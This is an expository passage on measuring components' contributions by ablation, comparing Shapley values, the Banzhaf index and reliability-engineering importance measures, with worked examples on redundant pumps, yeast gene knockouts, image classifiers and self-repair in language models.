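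Ren and colleagues prefer the first baseline because it gives the simplest dividends, with only one that isn't zero, w for the pair. The second gives four: 2w for the empty set, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. They then train baselines to remove existing effects without creating new ones, and measure the effects that are left over or newly created, where lower is better. Of the two common defaults, setting inputs to their averages did better on handwritten digits (0.30 against 1.17) and setting them to zero did better on small color photographs (0.66 against 0.80), so neither is safe everywhere. The trained baselines scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs. But sparse dividends are evidence of a good baseline only if the network really works through a few clean combinations of inputs. The worked example meets that condition because Ren and colleagues wrote its formula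 themselves.

### Credit from broken states

Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10 percent of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters at random breaks the network. Since the Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, about 90 percent of the weight falls on coalitions in which the network is already broken.

This does little harm as long as a broken network always scores the same, because restoring a filter to it then changes nothing. But broken networks' scores can vary. Suppose a classifier has ten components and works normally whenever at least eight of the first nine are intact. The tenth has no effect on the working classifier. When seven or fewer of the others are intact, it shifts the broken classifier's answer toward a more common category, which raises accuracy by 5 points. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other intact components, from zero to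 nine. The tenth component adds 5 points in eight of these ten cases, so its Shapley value is 4 points. Someone who studies behavior under heavy damage may want to count those points, but they don't help explain how the classifier recognizes anything.

Something like this happens in practice. When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from the face classifier, its accuracy dropped sharply from 60 to 40 percent, which they attribute to the 60–40 split between the classes. Presumably the broken network had switched from always giving the more common answer to always giving the rarer one. If the filters are restored in an order where one of them reverses that switch, that filter is credited with 20 percentage points even though the network still can't tell any two faces apart.

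Their estimation method avoids much of this. It starts from the intact network and removes filters in a random order. Once performance falls below a threshold, it stops measuring and gives every remaining filter a marginal contribution of zero for that order. For the face classifier, the threshold was 60 percent, the accuracy achieved by always giving the more common answer. For Inception-v3, their appendices mention both 20 and 10 percent, and the method skipped more than 90 percent of the filters in each order.

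Ghorbani and Zou present truncation as a way to save computation, because the skipped contributions are close to zero. Truncation also changes the total, since the credits in a truncated order add up to the intact score minus the score at the stopping point. If Inception-v3's score falls gradually from 74 percent, a 20 percent threshold leaves nearly 20 points unassigned. The truncated shares account for the full drop from the intact network to one that has just failed, which is arguably a more useful quantity than the drop to an empty network.

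The threshold can also hide real effects, such as the recovery that a second lesion causes in the Sprague effect and in the Space Invaders network. If the first removal pushes performance below the threshold, the algorithm stops before it measures the recovery. This may matter little when the goal is to find the most important filters. On the face classifier, the shortcut method's values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling, though that comparison mainly tested a second shortcut, which concentrates the sampling on filters near the cutoff for the top 100.

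### Exact for one state or simple for all

Shares that add up under a chosen baseline and ablation method still don't, in general, predict what happens when a component fails. Losing a component with a share of 80 may not lower the score by 80 points. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) show why in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*. In their example, a medical AI recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive tests and gives the tests weights of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor would therefore expect 2 units for a patient without the third test, but the system recommends 3, with new weights of 1.5 each for the remaining tests.

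Their theorem concerns any method that takes a model f and an input x and returns a function g from a restricted class of simple functions. In lesion terms, x is the set of intact components and f is the value function. They define two properties:

- The method is consistent for f if it returns the same g for every x.
- The explanation g is efficient at x if g(x) = f(x).

If a model f lies outside the simple class, the method is either inconsistent on f or inexact at some x. A consistent method returns the same simple model g for every x. If that g were exact at every x, it would equal f, so f would be in the simple class, which contradicts the assumption.

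In the pump example, adding up the shares of the intact components gives the right answer for the full system, 1, and for the empty one, 0. With only the pipe intact, the sum is 2/3, although no water flows, and with one pump and the pipe it is 5/6 instead of 1. The squared errors over all eight coalitions total 2/3. The best-fitting weighted sum with a constant term reduces that total to 1/2, but it gives the empty system a score of −1/4, and its weights for the three components add up to 1.25.

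Zhang and colleagues call Shapley values efficient but not consistent, and offer methods that fit one function to many randomly ablated versions of an input. On photographs divided into 16 regions, they measured how badly each method misjudged effects involving up to three regions. Their fitted function had an error of 0.246, against 2.023 for SHAP, a widely used method that gives Shapley values for inputs. But much of the improvement comes from using a longer explanation, since a function with effects of up to three regions has 697 coefficients and SHAP's has 17, counting the baseline.

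The theorem is also less damaging to the Shapley axiom than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues require a consistent explanation to be exact for every coalition, while the axiom ties the shares to only two rows, the full one and the empty one. Shapley values satisfy the axiom for every system, but the theorem rules out using the same few numbers to predict the rows in between. The conflict disappears if the components don't interact, because the value function is then a simple sum. If they do interact, the complete list of dividends is exact for every coalition, but it is as long as the original table.

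### Stating both conditions

A defender of efficiency can accept all this and make the smaller claim that the shares divide the difference between two conditions that the investigator names and measures. "This filter accounts for 80 points of the 162 between the network with every connection cut and the intact network" is a clear statement even if the first network's play is meaningless. The baseline becomes part of the question, as it does when someone measures a mountain's height from sea level or from the valley. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the lesion method to networks that generate images and text. For images, each pixel has its own total, so the baseline is an entire picture rather than a single number.

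This reply works against the charge that an empty system makes the sum meaningless, but it doesn't make the individual shares reliable, because the two end conditions fix only the total. With two components, the difference between the shares of A and B is v(A) − v(B), where v(A) is the score with only A intact and v(B) the score with only B intact. The scores of the full and empty systems don't affect this difference. Suppose the score is 0 with both components ablated and 100 with both intact, and one method of ablation gives 60 with only A intact and 20 with only B. The shares are then 70 for A and 30 for B. If another method gives 20 and 60, the shares are 30 and 70, though the end conditions are the same. An investigator therefore has to state how the partly ablated systems were made, as well as the two end conditions.

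The smaller claim also makes efficiency a much weaker argument for the Shapley value, because any single order of restoration, or any weighted average of orders, divides the same difference exactly. An investigator who only wants to know which filters to remove first may not need the shares to add up to a total, and can then use rules that weight the partly damaged states differently.

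## How much should each partly damaged state count?

Without efficiency, the other axioms still narrow the choice of rule. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, studied systems that either work or fail, where restoring a component never causes a failure. Weber required a component's score to lie between 0 and 1, and a dummy's score to equal what it adds on its own. The score also had to be a tally, in which each coalition counts for one fixed amount if the system works and another if it fails. Any rule that meets these requirements is an average of marginal contributions:

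ψᵢ(v) = Σ_S wᵢ(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over the coalitions that lack i, and the weights wᵢ(S) are never negative and sum to 1. Weber calls these rules probabilistic values, because wᵢ(S) can stand for the probability that i joins S and no other coalition. Different components can have different weights.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber show in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979) that symmetry makes the weights depend only on the size of S. They call the resulting rules semivalues. If a semivalue is to work for systems of every size, so that adding a null component leaves the other shares unchanged, its weights must come from a single probability distribution over numbers p between 0 and 1. To sample a coalition for testing component i, one draws p from that distribution and then keeps each other component intact independently with probability p.

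Choosing a rule now means choosing how much weight to give each level of damage. If p is always 1, the rule gives the single-lesion effect, which therefore satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity. If p is always 0, it gives the gain from restoring one component to the fully ablated system. The Shapley value spreads p evenly from 0 to 1 and is the only semivalue that is also efficient. Dubey and colleagues consider efficiency natural for fair division, but they wanted to describe the prospects of someone who plays a given role in a game. *Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) has mainly the same aim. Asking what a component does in a damaged system is closer to that aim than to fair division.

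### The Banzhaf index

Fixing p at 1/2 makes every coalition of the other components equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf index:

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, devised the Banzhaf power index in the 1960s to measure voting power. It depends on how many ways a voter can cause a "swing" in the outcome, as Dubey and Shapley (1979) put it in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*.

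In the system with two pumps and a pipe, each component can join four coalitions of the other two. Each pump makes a difference to one of its four coalitions and the pipe to three, so each pump's index is 1/4 and the pipe's is 3/4. The three indices add up to 5/4, although the system's performance is 1.

The sum, 5/4, is the average number of components whose individual failure or repair would change the outcome, taken across the eight possible states of damage. When only the pipe is intact, for example, there are two such components, because restoring either pump would start the flow.

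Dividing the indices by their sum, 5/4, turns them into shares of the performance: 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. According to Weber, most applications of the index have rescaled it in this way. Rescaling preserves the ranking and the ratios between components, but the divisor depends on the whole system, so the rescaled index no longer satisfies additivity or the dummy axiom. With the earlier dummy component D, which always adds 0.2, the indices are 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.2, while the total performance is 1.2. Rescaling to that total gives D 0.166 instead of 0.2.

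Weber gives a more dramatic example about voting, which also works with generators. Three large generators supply 40, 30 and 20 megawatts, and many small ones supply 10 in total. The system works if the intact generators supply at least 55. When only the second and third large generators and half the small ones are intact, the supply is exactly 55, so the small ones often decide the outcome. As their number grows, the sum of their indices grows without limit, while the large generators' indices approach 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8. After rescaling, the large generators' shares shrink toward zero, although they supply 90 of the 100 megawatts.

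If a tiny amount of capacity moves from the small generators to the largest one, the rescaled shares of the three large generators become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Moving the same amount the other way from the original arrangement gives them 1/3 each, so the largest generator gains share by losing capacity. Weber uses such cases to argue against the Banzhaf index for measuring power. They are stronger evidence against rescaling than against the index itself, because the unscaled indices of the large generators never approach zero.

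### From one level of damage to all of them

*Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) introduced a function that makes these rules easy to compare. It takes a number between 0 and 1 for each component, is linear in each number, and equals v when every number is 0 or 1. If each number is the probability that its component is intact, and the components fail independently, the function gives the system's expected performance.

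With probabilities a, b and c for the pumps and the pipe, water flows with probability

h = c(a + b − ab) = ac + bc − abc

The coefficients 1, 1 and −1 are the dividends of the two pairs and the triple. The slope of h with respect to a is c(1 − b), the probability that the pipe is intact and the other pump is not. The slope with respect to c is a + b − ab, the probability that at least one pump is intact. If every component is intact with the same probability p, the slopes are p(1 − p) for each pump and 2p − p² for the pipe.

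| Probability p | Each pump | Pipe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

*Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) showed that the slope at p = 1/2 is the Banzhaf index. The slope averaged over p is the Shapley value.

The same function shows how the two rules treat joint effects. A dividend d(S) contributes d(S) · p^(|S| − 1) to the slope for each member of S. At p = 1/2, each member of a pair gets half the dividend, and each member of a triple gets a quarter. In a set of ten, each member gets 1/512, so all ten together get about 2 percent of the dividend. Averaging over p instead gives each member 1/|S| of the dividend, so the members' shares add up to all of it.

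This difference can change a ranking. Suppose one component adds 0.3 whatever the state of the others, and another adds 1 only when two partners are also intact. The second component ranks higher by the Shapley value (0.33 against 0.3) but lower by the Banzhaf index (0.25 against 0.3). In the shortened formula for the yeast genes, both measures give the same order. The Banzhaf indices are about 0.39 for *RAD18*, 0.22 for *REV3*, 0.16 for *RAD24* and 0.12 for *ELG1*.

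The Banzhaf index is also useful for prediction. When every coalition counts equally, the weights in the best-fitting weighted sum are the components' Banzhaf indices. The weights in the best fit to the pumps and pipe, which totaled 1.25 alongside a constant of −1/4, were therefore Banzhaf indices. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) extends this result to components with different probabilities of being intact, weighting each coalition's squared error by how likely the coalition is. The resulting indices are the right numbers for predicting a randomly damaged system's score by adding up one number per component, and there is no reason for them to sum to v(N) − v(∅).

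### Components that wear out

Reliability engineers arrived at both rules independently. They call h the reliability function and its slope for a component Birnbaum importance. When every probability is 1/2, the slope is Birnbaum's structural importance, a measure for engineers who know a system's design but not how reliable its parts are. In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a 1981 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip point out that this is the Banzhaf index. They add that apparently nobody had noticed the connection, although the game theory was up to two decades older.

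Barlow and Proschan (1975), in *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, proposed another measure to help developers decide which components need attention most urgently. Their index is the probability that a component's failure brings the system down. Suppose the pumps and the pipe wear out, with all six orders of failure equally likely. If the pipe fails first, the flow stops. If a pump fails first, the flow continues until the pipe or the other pump fails. The pipe therefore causes the system's failure with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and each pump does so with probability 1/6, which are also the components' Shapley values.

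The agreement is exact whenever the components' lifetimes are independent and identically distributed and nobody repairs them. Let p be the probability that a component survives beyond a given time. At that time, the chance that component i would decide the outcome is the slope for i at p. Over time, p falls from 1 to 0, and i's failure is equally likely to come at any value of p. The probability that i's failure stops the system is therefore the slope averaged evenly over p.

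*Computing System Signatures Through Reliability Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) applies this average to a bridge system, which has two parallel routes of two components each and a cross-link between them. The slope for the cross-link is 2p²(1 − p)², which averages 1/15, while each of the other four components gets 7/30. Averaging the slope avoids working through all 32 coalitions for each component.

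Here the Shapley weights follow from how the components fail, so nobody has to regard the shares as fair. Efficiency also follows, because exactly one failure stops the system if no two components fail at the same moment. If performance declines in steps, the Shapley value of i is the expected drop when component i fails, and the drops must add up to the whole decline.

The justification covers only the question that the index answers, namely which component's failure finally stops the system. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip compare the component that gets the blame to the "straw which breaks the camel's back". If pump A fails first and pump B second, B gets all the blame for stopping the flow, although B's failure would have been harmless if A had still been running. A component that always fails before the system does gets none.

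The weights also change if the components' lifetimes aren't alike. *On the Extensions of Barlow-Proschan Importance Index and System Signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) requires only that no two components fail at the same time. The weight wᵢ(S) is then the probability that exactly the components in S outlast i. The result is still a probabilistic value, and the shares still sum to 1. It equals the Shapley value for every system only if each of these probabilities equals the corresponding Shapley weight, as it does, for instance, when swapping the components' labels doesn't change the joint distribution of their lifetimes.

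Suppose, for example, that one pump's failure overloads the other so that it always fails next. If each of the three components is equally likely to fail first, the pumps and the pipe get 1/3 each. Symmetry can also fail, even when the components fail independently. If failure rates are constant and pump A's is four times that of pump B or the pipe, A gets 2/15, B gets 1/3 and the pipe gets 8/15. A and B play identical roles in v, but B usually outlasts A, so B is more often the pump whose failure stops the flow. An engineer with good data on lifetimes should prefer these shares to the Shapley values, at least for predicting which component's failure will stop the flow.

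Dependence also matters when researchers use accidental damage instead of planned ablations. They might compare systems where a component is intact with systems where it is damaged. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip prove that this comparison gives the component's average marginal effect in every system only if failures are independent. If a useless bracket breaks exactly when a pipe does, the comparison gives the bracket as much importance as the pipe, although the bracket is a null component. Strokes pose the same problem, because a blocked artery can damage several neighboring brain regions at once. Random ablation avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which components to disable.

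### Which level of damage to study

For artificial networks, no pattern of wear singles out a set of weights, and the experimenter has to choose p. The usual Banzhaf choice of 1/2 can be a very poor one. Take a system of 100 interchangeable parts that works only if at least 80 are intact. A part makes a difference only when exactly 79 of the other 99 are intact. Since the parts are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 1/100. The Banzhaf index of each part is

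C(99, 79) / 2⁹⁹ ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 7 in ten billion, where C(99, 79) is the number of ways to choose 79 parts from 99.

The index is so small because flipping a coin for each part usually leaves between 40 and 60 intact. An experimenter who ablated parts this way would need nearly two billion experiments to expect one working system. The exact indices would still rank unequal parts, but any feasible sample would estimate every index as zero. Inception-v3 presents the same difficulty, because it breaks long before half its filters are removed.

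Raising p helps, up to a point. In the 100-part system, each part's slope is about 0.1 at p = 0.8, but it falls to 0.001 at p = 0.9 and to 7 in a hundred million at p = 0.95. At p = 0.95, the system almost never loses enough parts for one more loss to matter.

A high p does reduce the credit given to components that matter only in a damaged system. In the earlier classifier example, the tenth component adds 5 points of accuracy only when at most seven of the other nine are intact. Its share is 4 points under the Shapley value and 4.9 under the Banzhaf index, but less than 0.4 at p = 0.95, which better reflects how little the component does in a nearly intact classifier.

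As p approaches 1, however, the shares approach the single-lesion effects, so components that back each other up get almost no credit. At p = 0.99, each pump's slope is 0.0099, and only one random ablation in 10,000 disables both pumps. Chang and Hwang note in *Rare-Event Component Importance for the Consecutive-k System* that researchers have often studied p = 1/2 and p → 1 because Birnbaum importance is hard to compare at other values.

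Near p = 1, the ranking depends mainly on minimal cuts. A minimal cut is a set of components whose joint failure stops the system, and which contains no smaller such set. The pipe alone is one minimal cut, and the two pumps together are another. When the failure probability q = 1 − p is small, a component's slope is roughly m·q^(k − 1), where k is the size of the smallest minimal cuts containing the component and m is the number of those cuts. *An Importance Ranking for System Components Based upon Cuts* proposes ranking components by their cuts, and concludes that this has "distinct advantages" when the components are highly reliable.

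If the experimenter has no particular level of damage in mind, plotting each component's slope against p is more informative than picking one value of p. The Shapley value is the area under that curve. The pumps' curve peaks at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends, while the pipe's keeps rising as p increases. Each pump's Shapley value is 1/6, the same as if it contributed 1/6 at every level of damage.

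### Noise and sampling

The best-known argument for the Banzhaf index in machine learning is that its rankings are robust to noise. In data valuation, the players are training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the examples in S. Training usually involves randomness, so two runs on the same examples can give different scores. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proves that the Banzhaf index has the largest "safety margin" of all semivalues, meaning that it tolerates the most disturbance to the scores before it reverses the order of two clearly different players.

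Equal weights reduce the effect of measurement error because errors in different coalitions tend to cancel. Suppose a system has ten components, and each of the 1,024 measured scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The resulting error has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points in a Shapley value and 0.06 in a Banzhaf index. Most of the Shapley error comes from four scores: those of the empty system, the full system, the component alone and the system without it. Averaging ten measurements of each would reduce the error to about 0.10 points. Doing this for all ten components would mean repeating measurements of only 22 coalitions.

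The theorem covers errors in the scores when every coalition has a score. It doesn't cover the error from measuring only a sample of the coalitions, which ruined the Banzhaf estimates for the system of 100 parts. If none of the sampled systems works, a large safety margin helps little.

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares how the Banzhaf index, the Shapley value and a semivalue that favors small coalitions respond to changes in the performance measure, using public datasets for binary classification. The Banzhaf ranking was the most robust on nearly every dataset. In the Titanic passenger data, an example's marginal contributions under different measures agreed best for coalitions of intermediate size, where the Banzhaf index puts most of its weight.

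That advantage may not carry over to ablation. A model trained on half the examples often still works, so mid-sized coalitions are informative about data, but a network with half its filters missing may not work at all. Some changes of measure also affect the index, as the earlier square-root example showed.

Some models have enough structure to make sampling unnecessary. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives exact algorithms for classifiers that label a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples. For most systems, investigators have to estimate the values. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many existing estimators share a main source of error, which depends on how often they sample each coalition and how well a simpler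 function, called a surrogate, approximates v.

A weighted sum of the components is one possible surrogate. Its shares under any probabilistic value are its weights, so the experiments only have to estimate how the part of the outcome it fails to predict is shared among the components. Liu and colleagues' own method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to fit a surrogate and find which coalitions the surrogate predicts badly. It then concentrates new measurements on those coalitions and corrects for having sampled them more often. In their tests, EASE had a lower average squared error than existing methods with the same number of measurements.

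The same correction lets an analyst estimate several semivalues from one set of measurements, as long as every coalition that matters had a non-negligible chance of being sampled. If each of 100 components is left intact with probability p = 1/2, exactly 90 will be intact in about one in 10¹⁷ experiments, so the sample contains almost no information about p = 0.9. The experimenter can therefore choose the exact weights after the experiments, but has to decide beforehand roughly how much damage to study.

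## How should components that back each other up share credit?

A backup makes a difference only after other components have failed, so all its credit comes from damaged states. Its credit under the Shapley weights is easy to calculate for one essential component with any number of interchangeable backups.

### One pipe and k pumps

Suppose a system has one pipe and k pumps, and water flows if the pipe and at least one pump are intact. Restoring a particular pump starts the flow only if the pipe is already back and every other pump is still out. The order of restoration therefore has to begin with the pipe, followed by that pump. The pipe comes first with probability 1/(k + 1), and the pump comes next with probability 1/k, so each pump's share is

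1/(k(k + 1))

By symmetry, each of the k pumps gets this amount, so the group gets 1/(k + 1), and by efficiency the pipe gets the remaining k/(k + 1).

| Pumps | Each pump | All pumps together | Pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 9 | 1/90 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

Each extra pump divides the group's credit among more members. It also moves credit from the group to the pipe, although the pipe is unchanged. This makes sense to an engineer. If all the parts wear out in the same way, the pumps stop the flow only when all k of them fail before the pipe does, which has probability 1/(k + 1).

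But a reader can't tell from a share of 1/90 whether a component does little or has eight duplicates. Another machine might have nine small heaters, each of which adds 1/90 of full performance whatever else is intact, so each heater's share is also 1/90. Removing all nine heaters lowers performance by a tenth, while removing all nine pumps reduces it to zero. An investigator has to ablate the group together to tell the two cases apart.

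Duplicating a component can raise or lower the total credit its group receives. Kumar and colleagues work out the case of two variables, A and B, when C is added as an exact copy of B. Without the copy, B gets half of what it adds alone plus half of what it adds after A. With the copy, B and C together get two thirds of what B adds alone plus one third of what it adds after A. The pair therefore gets less than B did if B needs A, as a pump needs a pipe, and more if A can replace B. For example, if either A or B is enough to run the system, B's share is 1/2, and copying B raises the pair's share to 2/3 and cuts A's to 1/3.

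### Standby components and symmetry

Two pumps that back each other up may both run all the time, or one may run while the other stands by and starts only if the first stops. The value function is the same in both arrangements, since the flow continues as long as either pump is intact. Symmetry therefore requires the two pumps to get equal shares in either arrangement, even though the standby pump moves no water when both are intact.

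Philosophers of causation distinguish overdetermination from preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the difference with two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases, the bottle would still break if only one of the throws were removed.

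*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a solution proposed by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which is to hold some of the actual circumstances fixed while asking what would have happened otherwise. If we hold the standby pump in its actual state, off, removing the running pump stops the flow. Removing the standby pump while the running pump stays on changes nothing. This test requires knowing what each pump was doing, which the table of coalition scores doesn't record. Equal shares misstate how much water each pump moves, although they reasonably describe what the two pumps can do.

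### Never needed, or not needed yet

A standby pump isn't null, but a single-lesion study can't distinguish it from a decorative knob, because removing either one from the intact system changes nothing. If the system had nine pumps and needed only one, an experimenter could remove up to eight components at once and still never see a pump make a difference.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of a team of language-model agents in which every agent had an identical clone. The credit calculated by removing one agent at a time fell to zero, because the clone could always do the removed agent's work.

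Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same effect on the output when nudged slightly and the same effect when removed alone. Any score that uses only these three measurements must treat the two components alike, however precise the measurements are. The difference appears only after someone removes the component that the backup can replace.

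A positive Shapley value shows that a component is not null, but it doesn't show that the system needs it. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) raises this objection with the example of two AI models that always give identical outputs. Each gets a share of 1/2, although either one could be removed without loss.

### Backups in yeast metabolism

Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, measured how much single knockouts miss in a large system, a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. The model lists the cell's chemical reactions and finds the flow of material through them that gives the most growth. Knocking out a gene disables the enzyme it codes for, and the model then finds the best flow still possible. Deutscher and colleagues estimated Shapley values from random orderings of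 the genes, using between 100,000 and a million simulated experiments.

Single knockouts identified 131 genes that contribute to growth, and multiple knockouts identified 215. Single knockouts therefore missed 84 of the 215, or 39 percent, though the paper gives the share as about a third. Of the 131 genes, 101 were essential, meaning the cell could not grow without them. These 101 accounted for about 95 percent of the total contribution.

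Deutscher and colleagues present two ways of reading such results. The first is that the backups hardly matter, because a cell can lose any one of them with little effect and random mutations will rarely damage both copies. When other researchers tested about 600,000 pairs of mutations in real yeast, only about 4,000 pairs, less than 1 percent, were fatal together. The second reading is that single knockouts reveal too little of how the cell works. Those 4,000 pairs involve about 1,000 genes, and the cell can survive losing almost any one of them alone.

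The 95 percent figure is weaker support for the first reading than it looks. Suppose a cell has 101 essential genes and 57 pairs of interchangeable ones, 215 genes in all. It grows only if every essential gene and at least one gene from each pair are intact. The essential genes get about 99 percent of the credit, although losing both genes of any pair is fatal. If we restore the genes in random order, one member of each pair usually returns early, so the last gene needed for growth, which gets the credit, is nearly always an essential one. When many components can each stop the system alone, the Shapley value therefore gives them a large share, however vital the paired functions are.

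The results for individual tasks are more informative. Deutscher and colleagues also measured how well the model could make each of 41 constituents of the cell, including amino acids, nucleotides, lipids and carbohydrates, with each constituent counted as a separate task. Growth requires all of them, so a gene that is essential for making one is essential for growth. A single task has fewer essential genes, which leaves more credit for the backups. In some tasks, single knockouts revealed only 20 percent of the contributing genes, and these accounted for 40 percent of the contribution. Across all the tasks, single knockouts linked 148 genes to at least one task, while multiple knockouts linked 341.

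The additional links seem to be biologically meaningful. When Deutscher and colleagues grouped the tasks by the genes that multiple knockouts linked to them, the amino acids fell into one group and the pyrimidines, a family of nucleotides, into another. These groups did not appear when they used the links from single knockouts.

However, the model assumes that a damaged cell finds the best remaining way to grow. Deutscher and colleagues note that such models tend to be too optimistic about what an organism can achieve. Real backups may replace missing genes less well, so single knockouts of real cells may miss less than the model suggests. Even so, single knockouts aren't a reliable way to find which genes help make a particular amino acid, though they are mostly reliable for predicting how one random mutation affects growth.

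### Should copying a component lower its score?

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) argues that a component's importance should not fall just because it has a duplicate. The paper studies features used to predict an outcome such as a disease, and v(S) measures how much the features in S reveal about that outcome. In its example, which has the same logic as the pipe and two pumps, the outcome occurs if f₁ is present along with f₂ or f₃. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. If we add three exact copies of f₁, then f₁ and its copies get 0.15 each, while f₂ and f₃ rise to 0.18 each and rank above f₁.

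A biologist who suspects that a mechanism causes a disease might measure many proteins that the mechanism affects. The more of them the biologist measures, the less important each one would look. The four copies of f₁ still have a combined credit of about 0.6, so most of the drop in each copy's credit comes from splitting it among them, but a ranking of single proteins would not show that the credit had been split.

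Catav and colleagues' own rule gives each component its largest marginal contribution:

Iᵢ(v) = max over S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The rule follows from three requirements. A component's score must be at least its single-lesion effect, removing other components from the analysis must never raise it, and it must be the lowest score that meets these two conditions. The rule also has a property called duplication invariance, which means that deleting an exact copy of a component leaves every other score unchanged. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) likewise holds that a score meant to explain data should not change when a feature is duplicated.

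With nine pumps and a pipe, this rule gives every component a score of 1, because each has some coalition in which restoring it starts the flow. The rule satisfies two of the Shapley axioms, since null components get zero and interchangeable components get equal scores. It violates efficiency, because the ten scores add up to 10 and the system's performance is 1.

Scoring a component by its largest marginal contribution also breaks additivity. Suppose a system with components A and B is run on two tests, each scored 0 or 1. Either component is enough to pass the first test, but the second needs both. A's largest marginal contribution is 1 on each test, so its scores sum to 2. If we add the test scores first, restoring A raises the total by 1 whether or not B is intact, so A's score is only 1.

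A symmetric rule with duplication invariance cannot satisfy efficiency. If a single component produces a performance of 1, efficiency requires that it get a score of 1. If we add an exact copy, duplication invariance keeps the original's score at 1 and symmetry gives the copy 1 as well, so the scores add up to 2 while performance is still 1. Such a rule can still be additive. One example is to score each component by the gain from restoring it alone to the fully ablated system. This rule is additive and symmetric, gives zero to null components and is unaffected by copies. But it also gives zero to the pumps and the pipe, since none of them can start the flow alone.

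The case for duplication invariance is stronger for measurements than for machine parts. Measuring the same mechanism four times doesn't change the disease, so it seems wrong for the number of measurements to affect the result. Installing a second pump does change the machine, because the operator can now lose one pump without losing the flow. (Whether an investigator should count two copies as one component is a separate question about grain.)

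In a system that either works or fails, the rule gives 1 to every component that ever matters, as long as restoring a component never causes a failure. It is a good test for null components but doesn't measure how often the others matter. Because the rule takes the largest of many measurements, noise tends to make its scores too high. Catav and colleagues also assume that adding a component never reduces performance, which rules out recoveries like the Sprague effect.

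### When the rest of the network compensates

When part of a language model is ablated, the remaining parts often change their output in ways that partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Language models pass text through a stack of layers, which contain attention heads that move information between words and blocks of neurons called MLPs. At the end, the model gives every possible next word a score called a logit.

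In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how ablating a layer changed the answer's logit, both when the other layers kept their usual outputs (the direct effect) and when later layers were free to respond (the total effect). After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses offset about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

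In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary training text, though the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Up to about 30 percent of it came from normalization, which rescales the network's signal to a standard size. Ablating a head usually weakens the total signal, so normalization amplifies what is left.

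Newer studies disagree about what the compensating parts do. Gong and colleagues examined GPT-2-small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying that name. Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

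Gong and colleagues then ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew once the three main heads were removed. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. In 11 of 12 tests beyond this circuit, the ranking agreed somewhat with measured repair, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

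Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on when a component is removed. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They weakened this signal gradually rather than only deleting it. Of 81 smaller units later in the networks, 52 contributed more to the right answer as the signal weakened, roughly in proportion. They call these units counterweights, because many of them oppose the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal removes that opposition. They studied only this task in detail, but also checked the GPT-2-small circuit.

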